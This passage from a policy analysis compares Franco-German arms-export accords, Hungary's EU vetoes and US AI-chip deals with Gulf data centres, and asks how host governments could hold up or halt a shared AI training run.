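France and Germany had both accepted the European rules, but Géhin and Quéau show that the rules did little to align their decisions. In 2018 France issued 159 arms export licences for Saudi Arabia and Germany issued 15. Some of the gap reflects what their companies make and where they sell it. The rest arises because each government interprets the criteria itself, and no European court has jurisdiction to correct it. Hosts of a training run that adopted the same safety standard could likewise disagree about whether a particular model met it.

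### From Debré-Schmidt to the accord of 2019

France and Germany had tried to settle the problem almost fifty years earlier by agreeing not to oppose each other's exports of jointly made weapons except in exceptional circumstances. Their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, concluded the agreement in two steps, on 7 December 1971 and 7 February 1972, according to B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun* (2019).

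The agreement applied to only seven projects and did not specify which circumstances were exceptional. It also depended on the German government being willing to export. Gray (2016), in *Waffen aus Deutschland?*, writes that Schmidt, once among the loudest critics of the arms lobby, came to see exports as a way to court foreign governments and create jobs at home. In 2012 and 2014, by contrast, Germany blocked sales of French armoured vehicles by refusing to let German suppliers deliver components. In 2019, Atlantic Community's *Towards convergence in European arms export policies* described the agreement as effectively obsolete.

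The two governments announced a replacement in Toulouse on 16 October 2019 and brought it into force a week later through an exchange of letters. It keeps the old presumption in favour of joint exports and adds a *de minimis* (minimum-share) rule for national products that contain parts from the other country. If those parts make up less than 20 per cent of the system's sale price, the supplier's government issues its licence without delay.

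The table shows what this means for a French seller that needs German consent.

| Product for export | When Germany can refuse |
|---|---|
| French system with German parts below 20% of its value | Only if the sale compromises Germany's direct interests or national security |
| French system with German parts at 20% or more | Under Germany's ordinary export rules |
| French system with a German part from the excluded list, such as a missile, aircraft engine or combat airframe | Under Germany's ordinary export rules for that part, whatever its share |
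| Joint government programme, whatever the German share | Only if the sale compromises Germany's direct interests or national security |

Whether an export crosses the threshold depends on the price as well as the parts. If a French vehicle sells for €10 million and contains €1.9 million of German components, the German share is 19 per cent and consent is close to automatic. If the customer bargains the price of the same vehicle down to €9 million, the share rises to 21 per cent and Germany can again decide whether to consent. The supplier's government can also question the seller's figures. Géhin and Quéau expect this to cause petty disputes in projects with many contractors.

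Joint programmes get the stronger promise even though the partner usually contributes far more to them. The difference makes sense because the governments chose these programmes together and can discuss likely customers before spending the money. Under the French and German governments' *France-Germany industrial cooperation in the defence field*, each country tells the other about a possible sale well before formal negotiations with the buyer. A country that objects must say so within two months, enter high-level talks at once and do everything it can to suggest an alternative.

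The two-month limit applies only to announcing an objection. The talks have no deadline, and a government that still objects when they end can keep refusing, because the accord has no equivalent of the 60-day rule in Intelsat's interim agreements.

The permitted grounds for refusal also do not clearly cover a moral objection. Khashoggi's murder did not obviously compromise Germany's direct interests or national security. Germany could still cite its obligations under the Arms Trade Treaty, which the accord leaves in place. It could also describe its principles as an interest, but this would make its real motive even harder to identify.

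### What has happened since

German industry was optimistic about the agreement. The Canadian website SDQuébec quoted Matthias Wachter, of the Federation of German Industries, saying that under it "nobody can throw a wrench" into the other country's export plans. Géhin and Quéau called it partly an agreement to disagree, which fits the text better. It made decisions on minor components more predictable but did not bring the two countries' foreign policies closer together.

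The accord did not help Britain, the seller, which had not joined when Germany refused the Turkish sale. France, Germany and Spain signed a wider version in September 2021, which took effect in June 2022. Germany had therefore accepted a presumption in favour of joint exports before the refusal, as had Spain, which supported the sale. Britain joined on 5 December 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* does not list Italy as a party.

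Under the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026), the rule on joint programmes can cover existing ones, so Britain, Germany and Spain could now apply it to the Eurofighter. They have not yet tested it on a Eurofighter sale they disagree about. The agreement provides for consultation but has no arbiter or penalty. The UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025) requires a country to give six months' notice before leaving and to keep applying the rules to requests that companies have already made.

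In Forethought's proposal, a minimum-share rule would do the opposite of what the kill switches are meant to do. Each of the eight allies would host about 6 per cent of the equipment, so a 20 per cent threshold would remove every ally's ordinary veto and leave the United States, with half, free to stop the run at will. The rule for joint programmes would suit the project better because it binds large and small partners alike, but two months is a long time in a training run. If the equipment stood idle while a host prepared its objection, the waste in the earlier $40 billion example would be about $1.6 billion.

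Under export licensing, a fuselage stays in Germany until an official approves its export, so Berlin could block a sale by leaving the application unanswered. A kill switch for a shared training run has the same flaw if it relies on a key that members must keep renewing, since a government can let the key lapse and blame a slow ministry. The partners could avoid much of this problem by letting the run continue until the host has explained itself. If a government has to send a signed order to stop the run, its partners at least know who made the decision and when.

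## Hungary's vetoes in the European Union

Germany never publicly demanded anything in return for its consent to Eurofighter exports. Viktor Orbán, who governed Hungary for sixteen years until 2026, was sometimes more open about what he wanted when he blocked European Union decisions on Ukraine. His critics saw this as extortion, while his government said it was defending national interests, above all Hungary's oil supply.

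### Where one member can stop the rest

The EU's 27 governments take most decisions by qualified majority, which usually means 15 of them representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. They need unanimity for sanctions, changes to the long-term budget and each formal step towards admitting a new member.

Sanctions against Russia also expire unless every government agrees to renew them. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains that this rule covered the Russian central bank reserves that the EU froze in 2022. A single refusal at any six-monthly renewal would have let Russia take its money back.

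Expiry dates usefully make governments check that a measure is still justified, but they also let each member ask for something new twice a year. Hungary repeatedly threatened to refuse the extensions, according to MIA's *EU agrees to freeze Russian state assets indefinitely* (2025), and 24tv.ua's *Вдвічі довше, ніж зазвичай* reports that it used the extensions to win concessions. In January 2025, for example, Hungary agreed to a renewal after the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a statement on energy security. Russian gas had stopped crossing Ukraine at the start of that month.

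Suppose, for illustration, that at each vote a government has a 10 per cent chance of having a grievance worth a threat. Over four years, the chance of at least one threat is 10 per cent with a single vote at the start, 34 per cent with yearly votes and 57 per cent with six-monthly votes. The real difference between yearly and six-monthly votes is probably smaller, because a government can save a grievance for the next vote. AI chips that need renewed licences to run could give a government an opportunity to make a threat every few weeks.

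### The accession talks and the €10.2 billion

The EU could also threaten to withhold money from Hungary. In December 2022 the Commission approved spending programmes worth €21.9 billion for Hungary but blocked almost all of the money until Hungary met conditions on fundamental rights, including the independence of its courts.

A year later, EU leaders were due to decide at a summit whether to open accession talks with Ukraine. Orbán had announced that he would veto decisions on Ukraine there, according to MIA's *EU Commission unfreezes €10 billion in funds for Hungary*. On 13 December 2023, the day before the summit began, the Commission found that Hungary had met the condition on its courts and could claim up to €10.2 billion. On 14 December, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks, so his threat caused no real delay.

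That night he vetoed a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, which needed a change to the EU budget. His adviser Balázs Orbán, who is not a relative, had said Hungary's funding and Ukraine's were separate issues. But he added that they would "become linked" if the EU insisted on paying Ukraine from an amended budget, The Kyiv Independent reported. The prime minister also wanted the package to require unanimous approval every year, which would have given him another recurring veto. He accepted the package seven weeks later, on 1 February 2024, in return for a yearly debate without a vote.

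Hungary and the Commission both said that the €10.2 billion had nothing to do with Ukraine. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Hungary* (2023) lists the judicial reforms that justified the decision to release the money. A council elected by judges gained more power over the official who runs the courts. The Supreme Court adopted clearer rules for allocating cases, and it could no longer rule that a lower court had acted unlawfully in referring a question to the EU's Court of Justice. Public authorities lost the right to challenge final judgments before the Constitutional Court. Hungary had adopted the reform in May, seven months before the summit. Its regional development minister, Tibor Navracsics, said the government had "fulfilled all the conditions", according to RBC-Ukraine. Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, also defended the decision on its merits in DW's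 *European Commission unfreezes billions in funds for Hungary*.

The Commission kept the other €11.7 billion suspended, which counts against the idea that it simply bought Orbán's consent. But if it was buying his consent and expected him to use the veto again, it would also have held some of the money back.

Critics objected to the timing and substance of the decision. Euronews (2023) reported that the four main groups in the European Parliament had asked the Commission to wait at least until elections to the judges' council finished on 10 January. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2023), in *Transparency International EU deplores EU Commission decision to unfreeze EU funds*, said that Hungary had failed to show it took reform seriously. The Commission's legal deadline of 15 December does not explain why the decision on the courts came that week, because that deadline was for reviewing separate measures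 against corruption, which the Commission left in place.

Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024. In February 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the decision because the Commission had allowed payments before the required laws were in force or in use, and had not explained why, according to the Court's summary, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026). *EU Advocate General* (2026), by Daniel Freund, a member of the European Parliament, points out that Orbán withdrew his veto shortly after the release of the funds. But Ćapeta proposed rejecting the claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because Parliament had not substantiated it.

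Her opinion does not bind the Court. It weakens the claim that the release was legally sound, but it does not show that officials made a secret deal. The evidence would look much the same if they had approved a doubtful case at a convenient moment without one.

If there was a deal, the EU got little for its money. Accession talks cover six groups of subjects, called clusters, and opening each one requires several unanimous decisions. Ukraine's first cluster opened only in June 2026, after Orbán had left office. Ukraine's own preparations took up part of the preceding two and a half years, but Hungary was also blocking the process.

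### The freeze that no longer expires

By December 2025 the frozen Russian reserves came to about €210 billion, most of it held by Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium. The Commission wanted to use the money to back a loan to Ukraine. That would have been risky while any member could end the freeze at the next renewal.

The Commission therefore turned to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets governments adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, for instance when energy runs short. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) argues that Russia would spend the returned money on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, and that both would damage the European economy and force governments to spend more on defence and refugees. The regulation therefore bans any transfer of the reserves back to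 Russia.

| | Freeze under the sanctions rules | Freeze under Article 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed to adopt it | All 27 governments | A qualified majority |
| Duration | Six months at a time | Until a qualified majority ends it |
| Effect of one government's refusal | The freeze lapses | None |
| Result if the governments cannot agree | Russia can recover the money | The money stays frozen |

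The regulation requires a yearly review and sets three conditions for ending the freeze. Russia must stop the war, it must pay Ukraine enough for reconstruction, and its actions must no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy. The freeze continues if governments can't agree on the result of a review. The change resembles Johnson's reversal of the burden of proof in the Intelsat dispute, because opponents of the freeze now have to assemble the majority needed to end it.

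The governments adopted the regulation on 12 December, nine days after the Commission proposed it. LaPresse (2025) reported 25 votes in favour and two against. Hungary received no concession and caused no delay.

Orbán called the step unlawful and said it would do "irreparable damage" to the EU. The European Conservative's *Brussels Moves To Block Russian Assets Without Unanimity, Confirming Orbán’s warnings* took his side, but his sympathisers were not the only ones to object on legal grounds. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argued that the freeze remained mainly a foreign-policy measure and so violated the treaties. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly said that the freeze should set no precedent for avoiding unanimity. Their worry is reasonable, because most serious foreign-policy decisions affect the economy, and a broad reading of Article 122 would therefore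 leave little of the national veto.

Russia's central bank has also challenged the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). Kreilinger thinks the Court would probably keep the freeze in effect even if it annulled the regulation.

The other member states had already bypassed Hungary in a narrower way in 2024, when they decided to buy weapons for Ukraine with the interest on the frozen assets. Hungary abstained on one of the founding decisions rather than blocking it, and a committee then excluded it from the vote on the first payment because of that abstention. Hungary sued. Censor.NET's *EU Court has dismissed claim by previous Hungarian government* reports that the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. The court did not rule on whether the exclusion was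 lawful. States that agree to be bound by majority votes in a training project should therefore check whether any court could hear a complaint about how their partners count the votes.

*The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, concluded that Hungary chose not to object in December because obstruction had become too damaging for it. This does not fit the two votes against the freeze or Orbán's protest. Kreilinger warned instead that Hungary might respond by vetoing anything that still needed unanimity. Within about two months, Hungary had blocked a loan to Ukraine, though Orbán gave a different reason.

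### The Druzhba pipeline and the €90 billion loan

The freeze did not lead to the loan the Commission had planned. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, suggested that a majority could approve the loan too, but Belgium opposed it and Italy, Bulgaria and Malta wanted alternatives. At their December summit, the leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine against the EU budget. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia refused to take part, so the others used "enhanced cooperation", a procedure that lets willing members go ahead without the rest.

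According to the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets*, a qualified majority could approve the loan, but the governments first had to agree unanimously to adjust the EU budget. Orbán had agreed to the plan in principle. His partners had removed Hungary's financial reason to object, but Hungary could still stop the loan by voting against the budget change.

The Druzhba pipeline carries Russian oil through Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. The oil stopped on 27 January 2026 after a Russian drone attack damaged the pipeline in western Ukraine. Orbán accused Ukraine of delaying the repairs, and in mid-February he vetoed the budget change. Hungary and Slovakia also stopped selling diesel to Ukraine and held up the EU's twentieth package of sanctions against Russia.

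At a summit in March, Orbán said that Hungary would help Ukraine "when we get our oil", according to Darik News' *Орбан*. The Commission offered to send outside inspectors and to pay for the repairs from EU funds. By mid-April the inspection had not taken place, according to Știrile ProTV's *Ce i-a cerut Peter Magyar lui Viktor Orban înainte a-și încheia mandatul*.

On 12 April Orbán lost the parliamentary election to Péter Magyar but stayed in office as caretaker. A week later he wrote that Ukraine had signalled, through Brussels, that it would resume oil deliveries if Hungary then unblocked the loan. Világgazdaság's *Hivatalos* (2026) quotes his summary of Hungary's position as "if there is oil, there is money". Ukraine announced on 21 April that it had completed the repairs, and EU ambassadors approved the loan and the sanctions the next day. At that point Hungary's oil company expected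 deliveries to resume by 23 April.

The veto had held up the loan for about nine weeks. The EU adopted the sanctions package 57 days later than planned, having aimed for 24 February, the anniversary of the invasion. Economists expected Ukraine's money to run very low by June, and the Commission expected to make the first payment in late May or early June. The delay therefore used up most of the time Ukraine had to spare, and a veto in May would have been far more dangerous.

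Hungary had a serious interest at stake because it is landlocked and the pipeline supplied 86 to 92 per cent of its oil imports, according to Newsmax's *Hungary Backs EU Loan to Ukraine After Oil Deal* (2026). If Ukraine really was slow to make repairs, Hungary had few other ways to put pressure on it. Orbán called Ukraine's conduct "energy blackmail", and his account of the message from Brussels implies that Ukraine was also using the oil to bargain.

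Ukraine denied obstructing repairs to the pipeline, which Russia had damaged. Orbán had also gone back on an agreement by attaching a new condition unrelated to the loan. Blocking the loan did Hungary little direct harm, since Hungary was not contributing to it. Orbán had an electoral motive too, having made the dispute and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, central to his campaign.

Orbán got the oil he had asked for, but Ukraine might have finished the repairs at the same time without the veto, so the outcome does not settle who was right. The election also limited Orbán's leverage in a way that new EU rules had not. Magyar had said that he would not block EU money for Ukraine, so Orbán had only a few weeks left to trade his veto for anything.

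### Hungary under Magyar

Magyar took office in May, and on 5 June Hungary lifted its block on €6.6 billion of military aid, according to Zavadska's *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid* (2026). But the money had still not been released in September. The Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine* explains that governments disagreed over how much of it should reimburse them for past donations and how much should pay for new support. They had not had to settle this while Hungary was blocking the whole sum.

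The Brussels Times' *EU extends Russian sanctions until 2027, cementing stance on Ukraine invasion* (2026) reports that EU leaders agreed at a summit on 18–19 June to extend the economic sanctions against Russia by twelve months, until 31 July 2027. It was the first extension longer than six months. The German news agency dpa wrote in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* that the six-month interval had given states critical of the sanctions the potential for blackmail. Yearly renewal halves the number of chances to bargain, but the next renewal will still need unanimity.

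Hungary also continued to block parts of Ukraine's accession. After two negotiating clusters opened in June and July, Magyar's government held up the next two until Ukraine agreed to protect the educational rights of its Hungarian minority, according to UNN's *Hungary lifts veto on advancing Ukraine’s EU accession* (2026). Ukraine's parliament scheduled its vote for 12 October, and the clusters opened the next day, according to Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026).

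This demand was at least relevant to accession, because candidate countries must meet EU standards on minority rights. Hungary then delayed the last two clusters without giving a reason. Diplomats told The Kyiv Independent that the government did not want to look soft on Ukraine at home (*Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids*). Hungary withdrew the objection in November, but the clusters still needed more unanimous decisions before they could open, perhaps in December (UA.News, *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations*, 2026).

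The EU released funds for Hungary on similar dates. On 13 October, when the two clusters opened, it ended restrictions on €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). On 20 November, EU ambassadors took the first step towards opening the last two clusters. The same day, the Commission partly cleared a €10 billion payment after legal reforms, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026). Timing alone is weak evidence of a deal, in 2023 as well as in 2026. Orbán's critics would surely have called this a trade if he had still been in office, but even without a deal, a new government that wanted better relations with the EU would have had reason to reform its courts and drop its vetoes at about the same time.

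### Repeated vetoes and new rules

Ukraine's accession is the best evidence that governments use a veto over continuing a process more often than a veto over starting it. Orbán let EU leaders decide at a single summit to open the talks, but Hungary later obstructed one step after another under two prime ministers. Each step gave Hungary a new chance to ask for something after Ukraine had spent time and political effort on the process.

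The sanctions fit this pattern less well. Hungary repeatedly threatened to block their renewal but always let it go through. In 2026 it held up a new package of sanctions, not a renewal. Letting the old sanctions lapse would have greatly benefited Russia and united the other governments against Hungary, so a threat followed by a small concession suited it better.

Hungary's repeated blocking led its partners to change how they made decisions, but only in ways that didn't require its consent. They used Article 122 and enhanced cooperation, which were already in the treaties. They could not abolish the unanimity requirement by majority vote, because changing the treaties requires every member to agree. They also could not easily suspend Hungary's voting rights, because a single ally could have blocked the suspension. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a 15-year probation, for future members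 only, during which the EU could suspend their votes for serious misconduct.

A training project could adopt the Article 122 approach from the start by letting a run continue unless a majority votes to stop it. This would take the legal veto away from a lone government trying to extort the others, but also from one that had correctly seen a danger.

It would also do little about a host's physical control. In December 2025 the governments were willing to outvote Hungary, which held little of the frozen money, but on the loan they did not outvote Belgium, which held most of the money.

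## American AI chips in Gulf data centres

Belgium had a strong say over the frozen Russian reserves because most of the money was on its territory. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are acquiring a similar position over American AI chips. Their data centres are the closest parallel to a shared training run, though neither country hosts one. The host government has jurisdiction over the chips, while the US government decides who may buy more.

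Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund founded the company Humain in May 2025. According to UA.News, Humain then agreed with the American chip designer Nvidia to build data centres with up to 500 megawatts of electrical capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Most of the evidence about bargaining over chips comes from the UAE.

### Stargate UAE in late 2026

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that people often confuse two projects in the UAE. The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is its 1-gigawatt first phase. The Emirati AI company G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate it, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*.

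Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The report puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion. In *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, Cabral (2026) quotes a similar figure from the AI minister, who seems to have meant the whole campus. But a single large American site costs about that much, so the figure probably covers only the first gigawatt.

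The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. In June, Khaleej Times' promotional article *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) forecast the first phase for the third quarter. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive of a state AI company says work "never stopped" during the war with Iran, and the newspaper describes the 200 megawatts as nearly finished. In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and the later phases were only planned.

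The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a server with 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. On that basis, 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 servers, or about 100,000 chips, and the full gigawatt would power about 500,000 chips. Humain's first 18,000 chips would need about 35 megawatts.

### The licence terms of July 2026

Until July 2026, American companies needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send AI chips to the UAE. Getting one could take months, and delays were frequent, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. On 10 July, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the recipients listed in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

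| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Not needed | State-owned companies and contractors do not count |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 | They must become US companies by then or apply again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | No expiry date |
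| Anyone else | Needed | They can ask to join the list and should get a decision within 30 days |

The exemption applies only if everyone who will use the chips is on the list. National Law Review (2026) therefore disputes press reports that the UAE can now buy such technology without a licence, since the licensing rules still apply to anyone the bureau has not approved by name. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. No other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

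The bureau can change these terms quickly. The July rule took effect on the day it became public, because American law exempts such rules from the usual notice, public comment and waiting period. The bureau could presumably remove a company from the list just as fast. The table describes the position in July, before Commerce finalised an AI export rule in mid-November (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*).

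### Who can stop what

| Party | What it can do | When the effect is felt |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Cut the power or cables, withdraw permits, seize the building | At once |
| US government | Refuse further chips | When the site is due to grow or its chips need replacing |
| US government | Order American companies to withdraw software, spare parts and staff | At once for remote services, gradually for repairs |
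| Operator | Move its work to other sites | As soon as it has spare chips elsewhere |

The Emirati government could easily cut power to the data centres, because state-backed companies plan the country's generation, its transmission and much of the demand together. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, called data centres "sovereign assets" in November, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He wanted protection to cover substations, cable routes, undersea links and every supplier with remote access. He was talking about defence, but the government could also switch off the substations it guards.

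The legal publication Lawfare observes that American regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres abroad and fewer tools to deal with them. Their best tool may be their authority over the operators. Refusing a licence does not affect chips that have already arrived, but OpenAI and Oracle run those chips and must obey American orders.

The July rule covers transfers within the UAE as well as exports, so an Emirati ministry that seized the chips could not lawfully pass them to an unlisted state company. But the ministry is an approved recipient, and on a plain reading of the rule it would not need a licence to use them. Commerce could remove the ministry from the list the same day, but could not get the chips back. The ministry would have working hardware without the engineers who ran it, and would find failed parts harder to replace.

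### What the chips are for

There is no public sign that anyone has trained a frontier model at Stargate UAE, and its stated purposes are mostly everyday use. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. OpenAI promised nationwide access to ChatGPT in its announcement, covered in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*. OpenAI also wrote of building "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", so it has not ruled out training there.

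Location also favours using Gulf data centres to answer users' questions (inference) rather than to train models. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference is faster from a nearby data centre, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. Cheap power and quick construction could still attract training to the Gulf.

Halting an inference site does less damage than halting a training run, because no model is left unfinished and the operator can send questions to data centres in other countries. Users may notice only slower answers or tighter usage limits. The host therefore has less power to delay its partners, but it has more opportunity for theft, because an inference site has to hold a copy of the finished model's weights. Those weights would have lasting value to a host that managed to extract them.

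### What each side would lose

The UAE has spent heavily on equipment that is worth much less without American chips. State-backed companies are building a $980 million gas-fired power station at Al Dhafra specifically to supply data centres. A $6.1 billion project will combine solar panels and batteries to deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. Not all of this is quasi-rent, because the UAE could sell the electricity to other customers. But at full load, the first gigawatt of Stargate would use almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, about 5 per cent of the country's electricity consumption in 2025, and other customers would probably take time to absorb that much.

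The UAE also needs more chips. The first 200 megawatts are only 4 per cent of the planned campus, and if the UAE used them to extort its partners it could expect to lose the rest. This restraint will weaken if the campus approaches full size, although the UAE would still want newer chips to replace the old ones.

The Americans also have a lot at stake. Microsoft's investment in the UAE since 2023 is due to reach $15.2 billion by the end of 2029. The Emirati fund MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate's American data centres, and the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If Washington cut off the chips without good reason, the United States could lose some of this money. American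 courts and sanctions can also reach Emirati assets in the United States, which gives the UAE a reason to behave well.

Turning G42 into an American company could upset this balance. Suppose the first 200 megawatts cost a fifth of $30 billion and the owners write them off over four years. The owners would then lose $4.1 million for each idle day. The ownership shares below are invented.

| Emirati share of the loss | Host's loss per day (H) | Partners' loss per day (P) | Equal-split payment to the host |
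|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.5 million | $1.6 million | −$0.4 million |
| 20% | $0.8 million | $3.3 million | $1.2 million |

In the first case, the payment is negative, so the UAE would pay to avoid the halt. In the second, American investors have bought most of G42, and the UAE can demand money. Washington would gain legal authority over G42's managers, but the UAE, which controls the power supply, would lose less by cutting it. The calculation leaves out future chips and military support, which matter far more to the UAE than $1 million a day, so extortion for money would still be foolish.

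Halting computing on American chips would be less foolish for the UAE if the dispute were over something it regarded as vital, especially during a training run. The United States could threaten to withhold next year's chips, but that would not restart a run due to finish next month.

### Chips in exchange for concessions

The United States has used its control over chips to win concessions. Under the deal of May 2025, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. In return, a preliminary agreement would have let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. When the Commerce Department relaxed the rules in July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) stated that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its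 spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

The 2025 terms were hard bargaining but not hold-up, because G42 had not yet started construction and could have refused them without losing much. By July 2026 it had been building for about a year, and the US Commerce Department gave it nine months of free access to American chips, by the end of which it had to become an American company or apply again. That comes closer to hold-up, because G42 now has a large investment that depends on what Commerce decides.

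There are two reasons not to call it that. The July rule left G42 better off, and Emirati officials had already indicated that the company planned to become American and take on mostly American owners. It is not public whether Washington first asked for these changes. But the expiry date gives Commerce a chance to ask for more in April 2027, much as each sanctions renewal gave Hungary one.

The earlier licensing delays are hard to interpret. The Hindustan Times attributes them to a laborious process and does not mention bargaining. But an official could have pressed for a larger Emirati investment simply by leaving an application unanswered, as Berlin could with an export permit for Eurofighter fuselages. The UAE could not easily have distinguished this from ordinary slowness.

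Some American politicians suspect that private interests also played a part. Four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest. The White House denies any conflict, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles in the war against Iran, and this help would explain the July decision even without the investment.

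None of these accounts describes the UAE or Saudi Arabia delaying or stopping a data centre to get better terms. This is weak evidence that hosts can be trusted, because neither country has had much to hold up. With Stargate's first phase still under construction, a stoppage would have hurt the UAE most. Emirati officials did press the White House for better access to chips after the war began, but what they had to offer was military help. They cited as a precedent India, which received trade benefits after becoming a major American defence partner in 2016.

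### The Iranian attacks of March 2026

A Gulf data centre can be lost suddenly to an attack by an outside state. On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services. Brookings reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and that fire-suppression systems caused water damage as well. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

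Accounts of the damage differ mainly in how far the disruption spread. Brookings and The Straits Times both count three damaged sites, which The Straits Times places in the UAE (two) and Bahrain (one). The National mentions only the two in the UAE, which is consistent with its subject. *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, makes the broadest claim, reporting prolonged disruption to banking as well as cloud networks. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making the strikes look effective. But Amazon's own website supports the claim that the disruption lasted, because it still listed problems with the company's services in the region in September, more than six months after the strikes.

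That is much longer than the 30- or 90-day switching times used in the earlier examples, even though Amazon is a very experienced operator with data centres around the world. A host that cut the power would normally do less harm than the attack did, because the machines would remain intact. Iran wanted no payment from Amazon and could not have restored the service if Amazon had offered one, so the attack was not hold-up.

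In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

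In response, UAE officials now expect to spread the campus over several sites, according to four of Reuters' sources, and are considering underground halls, air defences, and backup power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north of the country. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

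Spreading the data centres around the UAE would protect them better from missiles but not from the Emirati government, which has jurisdiction over every site. It could also make them less suitable for large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

The war has also made it easier to halt a run under a false pretext. A host could close a site for several weeks, cite intelligence about an attack, and reasonably refuse to publish it. Iran might also cause a halt by threats alone, if they persuaded a host that the data centre was not worth the danger. Greece may have similarly influenced Germany's decision on the Turkish Eurofighters, though by diplomacy.

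### The case for building abroad

Brookings warned in August 2026 that host states "may acquire structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. The leverage would be hard to remove because moving a data centre is expensive, the same argument Klein and colleagues made about printing presses. A host's laws might also let it compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. If much of America's training capacity were in one region, the United States might have to promise to defend that region, as the importance of Taiwan's chip factories already suggests.

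The argument is sound, but the paper sets out questions for a nine-month research project. It gives no example of a host using such leverage and no estimate of how large the leverage is. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google is one of the companies on the July list, although the paper does not promote the Gulf.

Supporters of building abroad cite the shortage of electricity in the United States. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection there, and some local governments have stopped approving data centres. But Brookings also notes that the United States still supplies power to new sites faster than almost any other country, so the shortage does not prove that companies need the Gulf.

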